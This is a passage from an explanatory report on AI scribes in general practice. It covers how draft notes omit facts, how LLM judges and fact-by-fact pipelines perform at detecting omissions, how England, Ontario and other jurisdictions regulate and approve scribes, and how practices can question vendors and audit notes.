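**Reading the summary back to the patient.** The patient is the only other person who was there for the whole conversation. If the GP ends by saying, "So you've hurt your back lifting, and I'm giving you codeine", Mr Hall may reply, "Because of the ibuprofen, yes." Doing this while the scribe is still recording also gives the software a second chance to capture the fact. Some clinicians in the Californian interviews said that drafts could keep an early version of a patient's story unless someone restated the correction. The GP cannot expect patients to know which negatives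 matter, though, and should not read sensitive details aloud in front of a relative.

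## Using software to find what a note leaves out

A GP who has forgotten Mr Hall's remark about ibuprofen cannot add it to the note, but the transcript may still contain it. Software could compare the transcript with the draft and warn the GP before they sign it. The usual tool for this is an LLM judge, a second large language model that gets the transcript, the note and an instruction to look for problems. It returns a verdict or a score, sometimes with a list of errors.

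Judges are attractive because they are cheap. In tests published in August 2026, Fox and colleagues paid about half a cent per note for a simple judge, whereas a clinician needs several minutes to compare a note with a transcript. At that price, a vendor can check every note its scribe writes, and a buyer can compare products without hiring reviewers.

But an AI judge may not check for omissions at all. Composo, where Fox and colleagues work, uses a judge whose instructions included "Omissions are NOT errors". A practice told that "AI checks every note" should ask what the AI checks for.

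### Testing judges on notes with one known error

To test whether judges can detect omissions, Fox and colleagues used the benchmark introduced earlier, which consists of pairs of notes. Each pair has a clean note, which the team had checked against its list of facts and repaired where necessary, and a copy in which one fact is missing or one statement has been added or altered. For Mr Hall, a pair would be his full note and the same note without the allergy line. After the team discarded the pairs that failed its checks, 500 remained, 298 with an omission and 202 with added or altered content.

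The judge scores each note separately. It gets one point if it gives the flawed note the lower score, half a point for a tie and nothing otherwise. The average over all pairs is called paired discrimination, and a judge that guessed would get 0.5. One judge gave the flawed note the lower score in 27% of omission pairs and tied in 63%, so its result was 0.27 + 0.63 ÷ 2 = 0.585.

The team tried eight designs, which varied in what the judge had to check, how it answered and how many times they asked it. Four of them show the pattern:

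| Instruction to the judge | Added or altered content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Check accuracy, answer yes or no | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Check accuracy and completeness, answer yes or no | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Check accuracy and completeness, score out of 10 | 0.895 | 0.585 |
| The same, combining eight scores | 0.939 | 0.634 |

Across all eight designs, paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

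Even 0.63 overstates how well a judge would work in a practice, which has only the draft and no clean version to compare it with. The useful measures there are the share of notes with an omission that the judge flags and the share of clean notes it flags by mistake (its false-alarm rate). The design in the last row flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The yes/no judges that checked completeness flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of clean notes, so many false alarms that a GP would soon ignore the warnings.

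### Why a missing fact is hard for a judge

Like a GP reading a draft, a judge model can check each statement in the note, but a missing fact leaves no text to check. Fox and colleagues think judges fail to find omissions because the question "Is anything missing?" doesn't give them anything specific to look for.

Evidence from outside medicine supports this. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on poems, lists of numbers and sets of code changes. The models received each original with a copy missing about a tenth of the lines, and had to name the missing lines. The best model averaged 71% on a score that penalises both missed lines and wrong answers. When the researchers instead inserted stray lines into the poems, the three models they tested scored about 99%.

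Fu and colleagues suspect that language models miss omissions because their attention mechanism relates pieces of text to one another, and a gap isn't a piece of text. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved scores by 35.7% on average, which fits that explanation. Placeholders wouldn't help with clinical notes, though, because anyone who knew where to put them would already have found the omissions. The models date from early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

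People may not have the same weakness, since the physicians who edited AI-drafted replies to patients caught omissions about as often as inaccuracies.

### Rewording, voting and automatic optimisation

If the open question is the problem, asking it differently should not help much. Three changes together (asking about completeness, using scores and combining eight answers) raised paired discrimination on omissions from 0.500 to 0.634, but the judge still could not reliably identify individual notes with omissions.

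Fox and colleagues also edited the instructions of Composo's own judge. Deleting the line about omissions reduced the share of notes with an omission that the judge flagged from 16.4% to 13.1%. Explicitly instructing it to report clinically significant omissions raised the share to 25.6%. All three versions wrongly flagged 12.1% of clean notes, so the explicit instruction caught more omissions without adding false alarms, but the judge still raised too many false alarms to be useful.

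The team then used GEPA, a program that tests a prompt on examples, has a model rewrite it based on the mistakes, and keeps the rewrites that score better. One of the new prompts scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the original on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 consultations that GEPA had not used. A vendor that reports an improved judge should therefore say whether it tested the judge on consultations that were not used to improve it.

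GEPA did produce a useful prompt, which instructed the judge to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each in the note. The test's standard settings made the judge answer almost immediately, so it could not do this properly. When the team let the judge reason for longer before answering, the same prompt became one of the two methods that worked.

### Listing the facts, then checking each one

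Both methods replace "Is anything missing?" with specific questions, such as "Does the note record that ibuprofen made the patient wheeze?", which the model can answer by looking for particular text.

The idea comes from *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023). Its software lists the facts in a conversation, finds those missing from a summary and gives each a weight: 1 if it is critical to the possible diagnoses, 0.5 if important and 0.1 otherwise. A fact gets extra weight if few others point to the same conclusion, because a clinician could not infer it from the rest of the summary. Three doctors reviewed 330 facts and agreed with the software 80% of the time about whether the summary had omitted them.

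These weights suit a summary that a doctor will use to make a diagnosis, but they suit Mr Hall's note less well. His reaction to ibuprofen doesn't help identify the cause of his back pain, so it might get a weight of only 0.1, although it is the most dangerous fact to leave out.

Fox and colleagues instead use the severity grades described earlier. Their fact-by-fact pipeline has four steps:

1. **List the facts.** A model that sees only the transcript lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
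2. **Audit the list.** Another model removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. About 38 remain.
3. **Check each fact.** A judge decides whether the note records each fact fully, partly or not at all. The software looks again for any fact that seems to be absent.
4. **Apply a rule.** If any critical fact is absent, the software flags the note and names the fact.

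In a test on 47 consultations, the rule in the last step caught 20.6% of notes with an omission. Flagging notes that contained a low share of the facts caught only 7.6%, with the same false-alarm rate. One missing fact in 38 barely changes that share, which averaged 95.3% in clean notes and 92.9% in notes with an omission.

The prompt that GEPA found does the listing and checking in a single response and scores the note out of 10. Any score below 10 counts as a flag. On the full set of notes, the two methods compare as follows:

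| | Fact-by-fact pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes missing a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes wrongly flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost | $0.45 per note | About $0.05 per run |
| What the GP sees | The missing fact and its grade | A score below 10 |

The single prompt's rates come from a majority vote over three runs, so matching them would probably cost about $0.15 per note. The single prompt catches more than the pipeline, but a GP who sees "9 out of 10" on Mr Hall's note has to search the whole transcript to find out why. A flag such as "Reaction to ibuprofen missing" takes seconds to deal with. The pipeline's flags therefore seem more useful for a check before signing, despite being fewer.

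#### Is it the list, or more time to think?

The pipeline uses far more computing than a simple judge, which could explain its advantage. Fox and colleagues tested this on 131 omission pairs. Paired discrimination was 0.570 for a simple judge, 0.634 with the list of facts, 0.670 with extra reasoning, and 0.699 with both. A basic version of the pipeline, without the audit, reached 0.786. The list and the extra reasoning both help, but a separate verdict on each fact improves discrimination further.

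A more serious objection is that the pipeline might do well only because it resembles the way the team built the test, since both start by listing facts from the transcript. The team replies that a crude fact-checking recipe, with different prompts and a different model listing the facts, scored 0.801 on the same pairs. The team's physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best simple judge disagreed, without knowing which decision came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. No outside clinician has yet checked the judges' decisions in this study.

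#### What the two methods miss

The pipeline is poor at spotting invented content, because adding a false statement doesn't remove any of the listed facts. Its paired discrimination on added or altered content was only 0.661, compared with 0.978 for the single prompt, so the pipeline needs an ordinary judge alongside it.

Both methods usually fail to catch a missing line when the same fact appears elsewhere in the note. If Mr Hall's allergy line is gone but the plan still mentions his wheeze after ibuprofen, the software finds the fact in the plan and doesn't flag the missing line. Of 57 notes like this, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four, which is about the rate at which the single prompt flags clean notes.

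Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section of the note separately. Researchers at the scribe company Suki tried something similar in *Objectify, Don't Delete* (November 2026), using notes in which they had planted misplaced text. Given a single broad question about whether anything was in the wrong section, a judge caught every planted error but also flagged 70% of the unaltered notes. Asking about one pair of sections at a time, such as whether the history contained part of the plan, widened the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate from 0.30 to 0.72.

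The same judges did much worse on real misplaced text. They found only 13% of the passages that clinicians had marked as misplaced, and only 24% of their flags were right. The paper reports that narrow judges found a median of 95% of planted errors across eleven types, but a buyer should not expect 95% in practice, given the gap between planted and real errors.

### What this would mean for 1,000 notes

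Suppose a scribe writes 1,000 notes and 154 of them have an omission, the 15.4% that Fox and colleagues found in notes from three commercial products. The other 846 have none. With the detection and false-alarm rates from the benchmark, the results would be:

| | Fact-by-fact pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 38 | 57 |
| Notes with an omission missed | 116 | 97 |
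| Other notes wrongly flagged | 23 | 52 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 62% | 52% |

More than half of the flags would be correct, so they would be worth a GP's attention. But both methods would miss most of the omissions. With the pipeline, 12% of unflagged notes would still have an omission, and with the single prompt 11% would, compared with 15.4% of notes before any checking. If GPs read unflagged notes less carefully, the extra omissions they missed could easily outnumber the ones the software found.

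These numbers are only an illustration, because the thresholds do not carry over to notes from real products. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from the three commercial scribes, of which 87 had a confirmed omission and 174 had no confirmed error.

| | Fact-by-fact pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 51.7% | 85.1% |
| Notes with no confirmed error flagged | 22.4% | 44.2% |
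| Correct flags per 1,000 notes | 80 | 131 |
| Apparently wrong flags per 1,000 notes | 190 | 374 |

Both methods caught far more omissions, but most of their flags now looked wrong, mainly because real drafts leave out more facts than test notes with a single planted error. Some of the flags that looked wrong were probably right, because the strict review that cleared those 174 notes had also dismissed some genuine errors.

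The single prompt improved when the team flagged only notes that scored below 8. It then caught 32.2% of notes with an omission and flagged 5.2% of the others, but the team chose this cut-off on the same notes, which makes the results look better than they would on new notes. At the original cut-off, the false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% depending on the scribe. A threshold that works for one product may be useless for another, so someone has to set it for each product using that product's own notes, including some that a clinician has confirmed are complete.

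The pipeline's explanations were more reliable than its thresholds. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a confirmed omission, and in 34 of those 45 it named what appeared to be the same missing fact as the earlier review. The figure of 34 is rough because the team matched the descriptions by their wording.

### Showing the GP what may be missing

Software can highlight the parts of the transcript that seem important and don't appear in the note, instead of flagging the whole note. It is hard to choose how much to highlight. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to score each sentence of the source for importance and for whether the summary covers it. It then uses labelled examples to set cut-offs for both scores so that, on average, no more than 15% of a document's omissions go unhighlighted. The method gives 95% confidence in that limit, provided that new documents resemble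 the examples.

On simulated consultations, the software highlighted 88.7% of the omitted sentences. It highlighted 29% of each transcript, or about 15 sentences out of 52, and only about a third of the highlighted sentences were real omissions.

The 15% limit also depends on who decides what counts as important. The team set the cut-offs using a language model's labels. In a small sample of consultations labelled by two clinicians, the software failed to highlight 6.7% of omissions by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's.

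In a small trial, three clinicians completed 75 reviews of summaries of consultations and hospital stays. The clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions without software highlighting, and they and the software together identified 79.0% with it. Reviews took about 11 minutes either way, which is far longer than a GP can spend on a note. It is unclear whether highlighting improved the final summaries, because an automated check found similar reductions in omissions after editing with and without it.

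*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) bases its measure of importance on what doctors included in past summaries. The researchers trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences from the records doctors would include. Another model checked whether an AI summary covered the 100 highest-ranked sentences. For 25 admissions, two clinicians reviewed up to ten possible omissions per summary from each of two systems: this one, and one that used a language model to judge importance. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary from the trained system and 3.3 from the other.

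This approach would be harder to use in general practice because it would need many recorded consultations with notes that GPs had written themselves. The model would also learn GPs' bad habits. If GPs rarely wrote down what patients said about work, the model would treat the detail about Mr Hall's supervisor as unimportant.

Letting a language model decide what is important is also risky. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions were complete. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.49 and 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to review at least 90% of all answers.

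In DeLucia and colleagues' study, even when a model and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they fully agreed on the reasons only about a quarter of the time. In one case, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen, while the model flagged missing advice about pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The task was harder than checking a GP's note, because there was no transcript to show what the answer should contain. Still, the result is a good reason to ask a vendor which omissions its judge model found, as well as how often it agreed with clinicians.

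### Do other models do better?

How well software detects omissions depends on the model it uses. When Fox and colleagues repeated part of their benchmark with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a simple judge that checked accuracy and completeness flagged 19.9% of the notes that had an omission and 2.1% of the clean ones. The same design had shown no useful ability with the original model. On the notes used to compare the two methods directly, the simple judge using Gemini caught 16.5% of omissions and the pipeline using Gemini as its checker caught 22.1%, each with a false alarm rate of 2.1%. So the pipeline's advantage may shrink as models improve.

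Gemini still scored much lower on omissions than on added or altered content (0.683 against 0.961). Fox and colleagues cite one study, by Hussain and colleagues, in which models did better on omissions than on hallucinations. That study was about mental health chatbots and used a score that depends on how common each type of error is, so it doesn't directly contradict the benchmark.

Both papers from November 2026 relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, for much of their checking, so they do not show what the newest models can do. Fox and colleagues have published their note pairs, and running the single prompt once on all the notes in the main test would cost about $28 at the prices they paid. A vendor could easily do this for each new model, although a model trained on the published pairs might score higher than it would on unfamiliar notes.

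## Approving a product for use

A practice in England can buy an AI scribe that nobody outside the company has tested for omissions. The medicines regulator does not review scribes that only summarise. NHS England keeps a list of suppliers but checks only that their paperwork is complete, and under the NHS safety standards, suppliers and practices assess the risks themselves. Ontario tested scribes before approving them, but gave accuracy so little weight that a product could have scored zero for it and still been approved.

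### When a scribe is a medical device

In Great Britain, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. In guidance published on 29 July 2026, the MHRA explains how this applies to scribes. It judges the intended purpose from the instructions, labelling and promotional material, including websites and sales presentations. A scribe does not become a device just because it uses a large language model or because doctors use it at work.

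Three of the MHRA's worked examples are relevant to omissions. In Example 2, a scribe summarises the consultation, and the clinician reviews and corrects the summary before saving it. This scribe is not a medical device, because the manufacturer intends it only to help with paperwork. Similarly, the MHRA says that writing up a meeting between clinical experts is not in itself a medical purpose for software, even though the summary may be valuable for clinical decisions. By this reasoning, drafting Mr Hall's note is paperwork, even though the next prescriber may depend on the allergy line in it.

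Example 7 is the same software as the scribe in Example 2, but marketed differently. Its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes", which makes it a medical device, although it would leave out just as many allergies. A disclaimer like "this product is not for diagnosis" does not cancel such claims.

In Example 3, the software sorts information from the consultation into lists, such as current medicines, and may show "reminders or checks for potentially missing data" for the clinician to accept or reject. It stays outside device law as long as the manufacturer doesn't intend it to recommend anything new that would affect clinical decisions. The checking software described in the previous section could probably stay outside device law too. A warning that the note omits a reaction to ibuprofen mentioned in the transcript is a check for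 missing data, but a prompt telling the GP to ask Mr Hall about his bladder looks more like clinical advice.

NHS England seems more cautious. It wants suppliers to limit the risk of users getting a scribe to "identify missing consultation components", especially if the product is not registered as a device. This is compatible with Example 3 if "components" means questions the GP never asked, but neither organisation says whether it does. A cautious supplier might leave out a useful check for omissions, so a buyer who wants one should ask whether the supplier has asked the MHRA about it.

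If a scribe counts as a medical device, its manufacturer is legally required to monitor it in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA. If the device falls into class IIa or above, an independent approved body also has to certify it. None of these requirements apply to a scribe that only summarises. The MHRA names hallucination as a known hazard when it discusses which scribes are devices, but it does not mention omission there or set a test for it. Northern Ireland follows EU device rules instead.

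### The dispute over the new guidance

The NHS used to require suppliers that wanted a place on its registry to register their scribes with the MHRA as Class I devices, the lowest-risk class. The Royal College of Physicians, the professional body for hospital doctors, objects to dropping this requirement. It argues that scribes are "inference machines" because they decide which information is important enough to include in a summary. It also objects that similar products could face different rules depending on how their manufacturers market them, as Examples 2 and 7 describe.

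The college is also concerned that clinicians and NHS trusts would bear more of the responsibility than the manufacturer if a scribe omitted relevant information and a patient came to harm. It warns that a serious failure could destroy confidence and lead to harsher restrictions later.

The argument for the guidance is that regulation should match the risk. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to NHS leaders signed jointly with the MHRA's chief executive, describes the approach as clear and "risk-proportionate". Products that support diagnosis or act on their own remain devices, and clinicians still have to review everything a scribe writes. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, welcomed the clarity in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026).

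The college is right that summarising involves judgement, as the missing diagnoses in Scribe A's notes showed. But the old rule did not provide the missing test either. Class I devices don't need certification by an approved body, so a registered scribe could reach a practice without any independent check of its notes. Losing the manufacturer's duty to monitor the product and report serious incidents probably matters more, because an omission may do harm long after the consultation.

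### Safety standards and the hazard log

Two NHS standards apply to scribes in England, whether or not the scribes are medical devices. DCB0129 covers suppliers, which must assess how their product could harm patients and explain their reasoning in a clinical safety case report. DCB0160 covers the organisations that use the product. NHS England tells them to assign a Clinical Safety Officer and prepare a safety case, a hazard log and a plan for monitoring the scribe. A practice without this expertise can ask its integrated care board, the regional NHS body, for help.

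A hazard log lists the ways a product could harm patients and what the organisation is doing about each. NHS England names "missing critical information" as a possible hazard, but its example templates are still in development. A practice could copy those three words into its log, add "GP reviews the note" as the safeguard and learn very little. Separate entries for allergies, diagnoses, relevant negatives and safety-netting would be more useful. An entry prompted by Mr Hall's case might look like this, with invented test results:

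| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The draft leaves out a drug reaction that the patient mentions for the first time |
| Possible causes | Two people talk at once; the template has no allergy heading; the model drops a remark made only once |
| Possible harm | A later clinician prescribes naproxen and the patient cannot breathe properly |
| Severity | Could be fatal |
| Likelihood | 2 of 40 test drafts lost a planted drug reaction |
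| Safeguards in the software | The template always shows an allergy heading, and the GP has to fill it in before filing the note |
| Safeguards that depend on the GP | Repeat the reaction aloud; check allergies before signing |
| Remaining risk | The GP forgets the remark and enters "none" |
| Review | Every six months, and after any change to the model or template |

Safeguards that depend on the GP's memory are weaker than those that don't, so it helps to separate the two. The MHRA tells medical device manufacturers to reduce risks through design first and to treat warnings as the weakest protection. An instruction such as "Always check the draft" is a warning. The same order of priorities makes sense for a scribe that isn't a medical device.

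#### The question about omission rates

In an appendix for technical and product teams, NHS England tells buyers to find out what evidence the supplier has on accuracy, including what clinicians or other likely users have found about the "rate of errors, omissions and other dysfunctions". It doesn't define an omission there, say what rate is acceptable or ask for the standard used to review the notes, without which a rate means little.

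Suppliers must meet these requirements even during a pilot, which can last up to four months. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, may check whether a practice introduced the technology safely and trained its staff. NHS England's description of these inspections doesn't mention comparing notes with consultations.

### The supplier registry

On 16 January, NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking* (2026) announced a national registry of 19 suppliers. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* now lists 30. "Self-certified" means that suppliers declare their own compliance. NHS England checks that each submission is complete, but it does not endorse the products and leaves all decisions about whether to trust them to the local organisation.

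The public description of the application process, NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, lists what suppliers have to provide:

- an assessment against the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, the NHS's standard checks on areas such as safety, data protection and security
- evidence of benefit in the NHS, which can be a case study
- a video showing that the product has the required capabilities
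- a document on performance and monitoring
- a price list and information for buyers

The description sets no minimum for accuracy or completeness, so a supplier could meet every listed requirement without measuring how often its scribe omits an allergy. The January announcement said the technology uses AI "to accurately generate" transcripts and summaries, which could lead a buyer to expect more from the registry than it offers.

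The rules on device registration changed in July. NHS England published version 3 of its guidance, to match revised registry standards, on the same day that the MHRA published its own. Suppliers now need MHRA registration only "as applicable", but the public description still requires every supplier to hold Class 1 accreditation. That text may be out of date, although its latest notice also dates from 29 July. Neither document shows that the revision added a test for omissions.

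### What the National Commission may change

The MHRA set up an expert commission in September 2025 to advise it on regulating AI in healthcare. Its remit, in MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, names ambient voice technology as an urgent area of uncertainty. The commission reported a year later. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), its proposals include:

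- **Staged authorisation.** New AI models would start under close supervision, like learner drivers with L-plates, and gain fuller authorisation as they proved safe.
- **Continuous monitoring.** Manufacturers would have to show that a device keeps working safely in real use, instead of passing a single check before sale.
- **Public safety information.** Patients could look up a particular device and any incidents involving it.
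- **Stronger enforcement.** The MHRA would get more power to act when a product falls short.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October (Health Research Authority, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, 2026). Continuous monitoring would suit scribes because a new model can change what a scribe leaves out. But the proposals on monitoring and public information are about AI-enabled medical devices. Unless the government extends them, they would not cover scribes that are not medical devices, which are the ones that most need an outside check on omissions.

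There is pressure for more oversight of AI scribes. In *Our response to the National Commission recommendations*, HSSIB, England's patient safety investigator, announces an investigation into ambient voice technology in hospitals. HSSIB thinks the safety implications are "not fully understood", but its investigation does not cover general practice. Digital Health's *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds* describes a report in which many participants wanted regular audits and spot checks of scribes.

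### Ontario's test of 20 scribes

The most detailed account of an official accuracy test comes from Canada. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) examined how the province chose its approved scribes. Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, ran the process with advice from the health ministry and two health organisations, OntarioMD and Ontario Health. Since April 2025, doctors and other health professionals have been able to buy scribes from the approved vendors, but they can also buy from others.

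In the first stage, vendors declared that their products met certain requirements, such as producing comprehensive notes. In the second, Supply Ontario scored them. As part of this, it sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran the recordings through their scribes and returned the notes. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

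Supply Ontario approved 20 vendors. The assessors had found at least one kind of error in the notes from every one of them.

| Problem in the notes | Approved vendors |
|---|---|
| Key details about mental health missing from at least one of the two notes | 17 of 20 |
| Mental health problems or key details about them missing from both notes | 6 of 20 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
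| Invented content | 9 of 20 |

The invented content included referrals for therapy, blood tests that nobody had ordered and the reassuring statement "no masses found". A chart in the Auditor General's report gives only a figure of six for incomplete information, so anyone who reads only the chart will badly underestimate the omissions.

These figures are for vendors, but they can be converted to a rate per note. If six vendors missed mental health details in both notes and the other 11 did so in one, 23 of the 40 notes (58%) omitted such details. That is more than three times the rates that Fox's and Taylor's teams found for omissions of any kind (15.4% and 18%). The rates aren't directly comparable, because the Auditor General worked from the assessors' comments and does not define a "key detail". The two consultations also both involved mental health, which may have made them unusually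 difficult for scribes. Still, the result fits Draper and colleagues' finding that scribes often leave out psychosocial context.

The vendors could also have made their products look better by running each recording several times and sending the best note, because no one watched them produce the notes. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but Supply Ontario did not require a live demonstration.

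#### How the scores worked

The test had little influence on who won approval.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including controls on bias | 130 | 25% | 89 |
| Security | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Templates, languages and multiple speakers | 47 | 9% | 43 |
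| Ease of use, training and price | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 100% | 405 |

A local presence was worth about eight times as many points as accurate notes. Vendors needed 371 points in total to pass, with no minimum for any single criterion. A vendor that scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls could still have earned 407 points.

More weight alone would not have fixed the test, because two recordings are too few. Suppose a scribe leaves a critical fact out of one note in ten. The chance that it makes no such omission in two recordings is 81%. With 30 recordings, the chance falls to 4%.

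The rest of the process also relied heavily on vendors' own claims. Eleven of the 20 submitted no independent security audit or certification. Vendors had to describe their controls for bias, which could include mishearing patients with certain accents, but did not have to provide test results.

#### The recommendations and the reply

The Auditor General of Ontario made five recommendations about scribes, all to Supply Ontario:

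| Recommendation | Supply Ontario's reply |
|---|---|
| Give accuracy, security, privacy and bias more weight in future AI purchases | Disagrees, because it considers the existing combined weight appropriate |
| Set minimum scores for them (part of the same recommendation) | Agrees, "to ensure security and privacy controls are emphasized" |
| Follow good practice elsewhere, and have scribes make users confirm that they reviewed each note | Agrees, and will explore with vendors whether mandatory confirmation is feasible |
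| Obtain and examine independent security reports | Agrees, and already requires annual reports in current contracts |
| Require evidence of bias testing, or do the testing itself | Agrees to require vendors' results |
| Require live demonstrations | Agrees, but promises only to "consider" them |

The reply on minimum scores does not mention accuracy, so a future scribe might still be approved even if it writes poor notes. The recommendations do not include having Supply Ontario retest the 20 approved products, whose test notes date from before April 2025.

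The Auditor General cited the UK as a better example because the NHS required scribes to be Class I devices. The UK dropped that rule 11 weeks later. Ontario had already gone further than England in one respect, by having suppliers process the same recordings and comparing the results. England's registry has no published requirement for this. But Ontario then made the mistake of largely ignoring the results.

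### Australia and the United States

Australia's device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, makes a similar distinction to the MHRA. It generally does not regulate a scribe that only records what the doctor and patient said, but it treats one that proposes its own diagnosis or treatment as a medical device. This leaves GPs to catch omissions by scribes that only record, and the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners advises its members to check every note.

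A 2016 US law removed much administrative and record-keeping software from the definition of a medical device, so scribes that only draft notes generally reach clinics without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Oversight Beyond the FDA* (Pennic, 2025) summarises a report by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, on health AI that the FDA does not regulate. According to the report, a patchwork of federal rules, state laws and voluntary standards covers these products, including tools that automate administrative tasks. American buyers, like British ones, cannot treat a scribe's legal status as evidence that its notes are complete.

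### What to ask a vendor

A buyer therefore has to get evidence on omissions from the vendor or produce it. These questions cover the main points:

| Question | A usable answer | An answer to push back on |
|---|---|---|
| How many drafts lacked a critical fact? | The number of such drafts, the number tested, the date and the product version | "Our notes are 98% accurate" |
| Which consultations did you test? | A good number of UK GP consultations, including telephone calls and patients with several problems | A few demonstrations, or transcripts pasted into the software |
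| Who decided what was missing, and how? | Clinicians from outside the company who used the recording and a list of key facts, with their exact instructions | A user satisfaction score |
| What did the scribe leave out? | A list of the critical omissions, grouped by type | An average severity score |
| How does your safety case deal with omissions? | The DCB0129 report, with separate hazards and safeguards for each important type of fact | "We're on the NHS registry" |
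| Does software check each draft for missing facts? | Its detection and false-alarm rates on notes from this scribe | "AI checks every note" |
| What happens when you change the model? | Advance notice, a repeat of the same test and the new results | "We're always improving" |
| Are any features medical devices? | A written intended purpose for each feature, and proof of registration where needed | A disclaimer |

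A good reply to the first four questions might read like this invented one:

> In September 2026 we tested version 4.2 on 200 recorded UK GP consultations, 40 of them by telephone. Two GPs who don't work for us compared each draft note with a list of key facts taken from the audio. In 19 drafts (9.5%), both GPs found a critical fact missing. Eleven of the 19 left out an allergy or a medicine. We enclose the GPs' instructions and all 19 examples.

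A rate of 9.5% is far more useful than "98% accurate", although it sounds worse. Allowing for chance, the true rate on similar consultations is probably between 6% and 14%. The practice also learns to check allergies and medicines first, and its own GPs can read the 19 examples and decide whether they agree with the grades.

Many vendors may not have figures like these. A practice that still likes the product can ask for a trial and repeat Ontario's test with more recordings and a witness from the practice. Staff could act out 30 typical consultations, each with a few planted facts such as a new drug reaction, a relevant negative and a specific safety-netting instruction. The witness should run the recordings through the scribe and save the first draft of each note. Acted consultations keep patient data out of the test, and the practice can reuse the recordings for two or three products.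 The practice should decide beforehand which results would rule a product out, because staff who already like a scribe can easily excuse a missing allergy.

The answers about updates belong in the contract. In their joint letter, NHS England and the MHRA tell NHS trusts and integrated care boards to secure rights to monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes in what the product does, including when the supplier updates its AI model. A small practice has less bargaining power than a hospital trust, but it can ask its integrated care board to negotiate these terms for several practices together. The practice should also keep its test recordings so it can rerun them after each update.

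## Auditing notes and reporting errors once a scribe is in use

A scribe that passes a practice's trial in January may write different notes by June, as the supplier may have changed the language model without telling the practice. The MHRA tells manufacturers to check after every change whether the product has become a medical device, but a new version that has not become one could still leave out more allergies than the old one.

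Practices also make changes that can affect the notes. A GP who shortens a template to make notes tidier may delete the heading that made the scribe record allergies. A practice's patients will also differ from the actors in a trial. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, by Taylor's team, gives both software drift and changes in physician behaviour as reasons for long-term monitoring.

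NHS England tells organisations to keep auditing their clinical documentation, and to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. It doesn't say how many notes to check or how to check them.

A vendor's accuracy figure is a poor substitute for a practice's own audit. In *The Clinician's Perspective* (2026), a blog post published by the scribe company Tandem Health, a GP writes that the company's monthly audits have consistently found accuracy of at least 96%. The post doesn't explain what the 96% is a share of. If it is the share of key facts recorded correctly, and a note needs 25 of them, an average of one fact per note could be wrong or missing.

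### A local audit

The audit below applies the methods described earlier to a practice's own consultations, but nobody has tested it as a whole. It compares the recording with the draft to find what the scribe left out, and with the signed note to find what never reached the record. The difference between the two sets of omissions shows how much the GPs caught.

1. **Decide what result would stop use.** As with a trial before buying, write this down before anyone looks at a note.
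2. **Save the recording, the first draft and the signed note.** Check that the recording lasts as long as the appointment did. Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* cites a case in which a recording stopped halfway and the software invented the rest. A reviewer with only half the conversation would not notice omissions from the other half.
3. **Draw a random sample from the appointment list.** If GPs choose the notes, they may choose good ones. Count the consultations where the patient objected to the scribe or the GP threw the draft away, since these may be the difficult ones.
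4. **Draw a separate sample of risky visits.** These include telephone calls, consultations with an interpreter or several people in the room, mental health problems, and patients with several complaints.
5. **Review blind.** Once reviewers have listed the key facts from the recording, they get the two notes in random order, without being told which is the draft. Reviewers from another practice are less likely to recognise the GP's voice.
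6. **Grade each missing fact.** Use a written rubric and two independent reviewers, as described earlier, and then ask the GP which omissions were deliberate.
7. **Record the conditions.** Note the date, the product version if the supplier will give it, the template and when someone last edited it.

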